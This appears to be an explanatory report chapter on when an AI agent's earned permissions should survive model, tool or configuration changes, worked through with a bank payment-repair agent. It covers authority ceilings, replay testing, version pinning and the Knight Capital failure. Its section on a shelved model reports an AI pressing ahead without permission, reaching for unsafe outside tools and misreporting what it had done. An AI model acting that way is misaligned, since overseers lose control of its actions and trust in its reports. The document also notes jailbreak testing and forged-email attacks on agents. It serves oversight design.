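An agent's track record reflects the model and everything else that produced the results. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) include the agent's instructions, memory, tools and any agents it delegates work to. They also include the task and the controls around the agent, because a change in either can make an old permission unsuitable even if the agent hasn't changed.

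The record should also include the model's settings. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model's error rate on prompts designed to cause errors was 16.7% at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort. If a bank lowered the effort to save money, the error rate in its record might no longer apply, even though the model was the same.

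Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The examples here apply them to the payment-repair agent.

| Class of change | Example | Why the old permission may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, new instructions or new stored memory | The agent may choose different repairs |
| Capability | A tool that edits clients' saved account details | The agent can do new kinds of damage |
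| Delegation | A second agent looks up bank codes | Nobody has assessed the second agent |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from correcting payments to releasing them | Mistakes become harder to undo |
| Trust context | The agent saves text from a payment message as a rule | An outsider can influence later repairs |
| Enforcement | Staff switch off a check on account names | The permission relied on that check |

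None of these changes automatically requires new permission. Zhang and Zhang want the organisation to reassess whatever the change affects. Size is a poor guide to whether a change matters. Shajari points out that a small configuration change can matter when a large change outside the agent does not.

### A list of permitted changes and a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang would have the bank fix three things when it first gives the agent authority:

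1. The ceiling, which is everything the agent could ever have permission to do.
2. The agent's starting authority, which may be much smaller.
3. A list of the kinds of change that the permission can survive, which they call the transition envelope.

Software outside the agent's control then checks each action. If the agent has undergone a change that isn't on the list, the software suspends the permission, even if the next action is harmless. A switch to another supplier's model might have this effect. If every change is on the list, the agent keeps its permission, but its authority can still move. It can shrink at any time and grow only when the evidence meets a condition that the bank set at the start. In either case,

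active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling,

where ∩ means the overlap between the two. Suppose the ceiling covers bank codes and beneficiary names but not account numbers, and the agent starts with bank codes alone. After a good run, someone proposes adding names and account numbers. The agent gets only the names.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no series of changes can take the agent's actions beyond the ceiling, as long as every action passes through the checking software, the agent can't alter that software, and no delegated agent gets more authority than the one that created it. The software's information about what the agent can do must also be accurate. In their counterexample, a coding agent gains a network tool, but the software's information isn't updated. The software then approves what looks like a local test, which sends data to an outside server.

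The proof does not show that an action within the ceiling is correct, so the agent could still enter the wrong bank code. Permitted changes that are harmless alone can also become dangerous together, which Zhang and Zhang call compositional drift. For example, a bank might let the agent read a new inbox and later let it update saved account details. A forged email could then redirect every future payment to a supplier.

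### Why a good record can't raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent can earn more authority below the ceiling through a good record. They object to raising the ceiling itself because of that record, since an agent can produce a good record and still be unsafe. An agent under a fraudster's influence could repair 2,995 payments correctly and misuse its authority on the next one. If an agent can reach the highest level of authority through good behaviour alone, the bank's only guarantee against such an agent is the limit at that level, whatever level the agent is at now.

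The bank gets a stronger guarantee if promotion also requires something the agent can't produce, such as a test controlled by an independent evaluator or a new human signature. The bank's reviewers are independent of the agent, which helps with honest mistakes. But they judge only the repairs the agent chose to make, so their labels don't rule out a later change in its behaviour. For the same reason, a risk committee adds little if it signs whenever the record is clean. The committee should also consider other evidence, such as how the agent responds to attempts to trick it into changing an account number.

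The best argument for a fixed ceiling is that it lets the bank rely on imperfect evidence below it. If the bank trusts an unreliable record, the worst result is that the agent reaches a limit the bank had already accepted. This holds however accurate the agent is, but it depends on where the bank sets the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang have no general method for setting it low enough to protect the bank without interrupting useful work.

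They also warn that an agent's authority tends to rise and stay high, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces it to expire. They propose removing permissions the agent hasn't used for a while. For example, a bank might withdraw authority over one country's payments if the agent hasn't handled any for 60 days. This reduces the risk of accidents, and the agent could earn the permission again.

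Zhang and Zhang say they have not measured how often changes make old permissions unsafe, or what their scheme would cost to run. They propose measuring how often permissions survive changes, how often an agent then exceeds its original limits, how often harmless changes suspend it, and how often users must give permission again. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists similar measures. Until someone collects this data, a bank can't use the scheme to work out how many old payments should count.

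### Restart, carry over or discount

Suppose the agent has 10,000 clean actions when its model changes. The bank wants to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 again, which takes 2,995 clean actions, and it has three simple options. The last column compares full approval with a 5% sample, which costs $760 a day less.

| Policy | Old actions counted | New clean actions needed | Working days | Extra review cost |
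|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at zero | 0 | 2,995 | 15 | $11,400 |
| Keep 20% | 2,000 | 995 | 5 | $3,800 |
| Carry everything over | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Like any credit for earlier tests, the 20% is a judgement, and small changes to it greatly affect how many clean actions the new version would need. It would need 1,995 at 10% but none at 30%, because the old record alone would then count as 3,000.

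A fixed percentage also gives too much credit to long records. After 75 working days, the old version would have 15,000 clean actions, and 20% of those would be enough to promote any replacement without a single check. The bank could prevent this by capping the credit in advance, for instance at half of what the test requires.

Another problem with discounting is that an update may leave nearly all of an agent's behaviour intact or break something badly, and a 20% credit fits neither case well. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 90% chance that the new version still gets 1 action in 5,000 wrong, and a 10% chance that its error rate has jumped to 1%. After one clean day of 200 fully reviewed payments, the chance of the bad outcome falls from 10% to about 1.5%. If the bad outcome were an error rate of only 1 in 500, its chance would fall only to about 7%. A short trial is therefore much more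 likely to reveal a serious fault than a slight decline.

The choice of policy makes little difference for hard cases. A 50-day record includes 200 of them, so keeping 20% would preserve 40 cases and shorten a nine-year wait by 10 days.

A bank could instead keep the parts of a record that a change doesn't affect. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach to permissions. Its software tracks which parts of a user's instruction each permission depends on. When the user revises the instruction, the software cancels only the affected permissions and asks for any that are missing. In tests with three language models on two tasks, it improved both safety and task success. If a bank rewrote its rule on account numbers, it could restart the agent's record on account numbers and keep its record on bank codes.

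Relying on the earlier record is harder to justify for a new model, which may behave differently in every action class. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey, notes that even an update meant for one task can affect others. It adds that a log of updates identifies what changed but can't establish which behaviours have been lost. To find that out, the bank has to run the new version.

### Replaying old payments

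The bank already has thousands of old payments to test it on. A replay could work like this:

1. The bank gives the new version the original inputs without the answers, and blocks its connection to the payment system.
2. It also runs the old version again, to see how often the same agent gives a different answer by chance.
3. A person checks the payments on which the new version disagrees with the record.

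Suppose the bank replays 10,000 logged payments through the new version, and it disagrees with the old version on 120. Checking those costs $480, while checking all 10,000 would cost $40,000. The reviewer finds that both answers are acceptable in 115 cases, the old version was wrong in two, and the new version is wrong in three. The replay has also found two errors that the original reviewers missed. The bank should compare the cost of the errors as well as their number, because one of the new version's three may be a hard case.

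A replay with no new errors is much better evidence than a guess at 20%. By the zero-error rule, the update would add errors to at most about 0.03% of payments like those in the log. The old record's upper limit was also 0.03%, so the new version's would be about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. The bank could be 95% confident in each limit, and therefore at least 90% confident in their sum. This assumes that reviewers caught every error in the old record and judge every disagreement correctly. For hard cases, there are only 200 payments to replay, so the limit on added errors is 1.5%.

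Replaying each case once may miss errors that the agent makes only some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An agent that gets a particular payment right nine times in ten will usually pass one replay, but it has only a 59% chance of passing five in a row. The bank could replay its 200 hard cases five times each and have people check any case where the answers vary.

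A bank can keep a collection of past errors, near misses and fraudulent messages and test every new version of the model on it. Passing would show that the known failures haven't come back. Suppliers run related tests. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that it had found in earlier testing.

Replay can't test what would have happened after a different decision. If the new version asks a client for an invoice and the old one didn't, the log contains no reply. The log also doesn't contain new methods that fraudsters may try. A bank-code directory may have changed since the original payment, which would make a correct answer look wrong. The bank may also have used the same payments to write the agent's instructions, which would make the new version's replay results look better than they should. And if an agent tends to use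 tools it shouldn't, a test that doesn't offer those tools won't show it. Even after a good replay, the new version still needs a period of live work under per-action approval.

### Pinning a version

A bank can put off this work by pinning a version, which means asking the supplier for one fixed release instead of the newest. It can also make the agent's access depend on the rest of the configuration. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its instructions, model name, tools and memory. Any change to these would cancel the credentials until someone authorised the agent again.

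Such a strict match would interrupt a lot of harmless work. If the payment-repair agent saved a note after each payment, it would lose its authority 200 times a day. The bank could leave ordinary notes out of the fingerprint, but it would then need another way to stop a fraudster's message from becoming one of the agent's rules.

A fingerprint also can't reveal a change that keeps the same model name. Zhang and Zhang warn that suppliers may change a model without customers being able to see it. The bank can check for such changes by rerunning the same 200 old payments every night. Suppose the agent normally gives a different answer on 1% of them, and the bank sets an alarm for seven or more different answers. The alarm would go off by chance less than once in 200 nights. If a hidden change raised the share to 5%, the alarm would go off on the first night about 88% of the time. A change that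 affected only rare kinds of payment could still go undetected.

Pinning a model can also weaken security. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a bank that kept the older model to protect its record would be keeping the one that is easier to jailbreak.

The supplier may eventually retire the pinned version, and the bank then has to move whether or not it has finished testing the replacement. It should start those tests while the old version still does the work. If replay takes five working days and the live trial 15, the bank needs at least four weeks' notice, and more if it wants time to fix a fault and try again. If the replacement hasn't passed by the retirement date, the bank shouldn't lower its standard. People can instead approve each of the replacement's actions or repair the payments themselves.

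### New models arrive faster than records build up

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, about 53 working days later. This section compares that gap with the time the payment-repair agent needs to build a clean record.

| Error rate to rule out | Working days needed | Compared with the 53-day gap |
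|---|---|---|
| 2.2%, routine cases | 1 | 2% of it |
| 1 in 1,000, all cases | 15 | 28% of it |
| 1 in 10,000, all cases | 150 | Almost three times as long |
| 1 in 3,000, hard cases | About 2,250 | More than 40 times as long |

A bank that adopted every new Astra model and restarted its record each time would spend more than a quarter of its time under full review to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. OpenAI updated its cheaper Sol line even more often. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) dates GPT-6 Sol to late September, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol.

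These are one supplier's releases over one autumn, and a bank doesn't have to adopt each of them. Skipping every other version would halve the work, but it would not help with hard cases, because no supplier is likely to keep a model available for nine years.

### A newer model need not be safer

A bank shouldn't assume that an update preserves good behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned release between those two versions of Astra, after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

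The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up when a task gets hard. These goals can easily conflict in payment repair, where a persistent agent that finds an account change blocked might look for another way to make the payment go through. A bank could not predict this from the predecessor's record of correct bank codes. An agent that misreports its actions also makes the log less reliable.

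GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers, so the case is also evidence that a supplier's tests can catch a bad update. But a released model can have similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Some updates improve a model's behavior. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving its predecessor. A bank can therefore infer very little from the version number about whether to expect an improvement, and it should test for attempts to exceed authority separately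 from accuracy.

### Knight Capital's missing update

Relying on an old record after a software change was dangerous long before AI agents existed. Knight Capital was an established US trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million after a faulty update to the software that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how it happened.

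Knight was preparing for a new stock exchange programme that opened that day. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the code that signalled to the function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

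Seven servers correctly handled customer orders that carried the marker, but the eighth kept sending orders long after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so orders carrying the marker triggered the old function there too. A bank could make a similar mistake by restoring its agent's previous model while keeping instructions and tools written for the new one. The previous model's record wouldn't cover that combination, so the bank should test the rollback before it installs the update.

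The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It also found that Knight lacked adequate controls on the orders leaving the system, so the update wasn't the only cause. In its announcement of the charges, the SEC criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents. In one of these, in October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost nearly $7.5 million. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

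An AI agent is harder to predict than Knight's software, which followed fixed rules, but a bank can miss a server during an update in the same way. Suppose a bank runs eight equally busy copies of the payment-repair agent and one misses an update. If that copy gets 5% of its repairs wrong and the others make no errors, the overall error rate is about 0.6%, well below the 2.2% break-even rate. The bank would see the problem only if it logged which version handled each payment and kept a separate record for each version.
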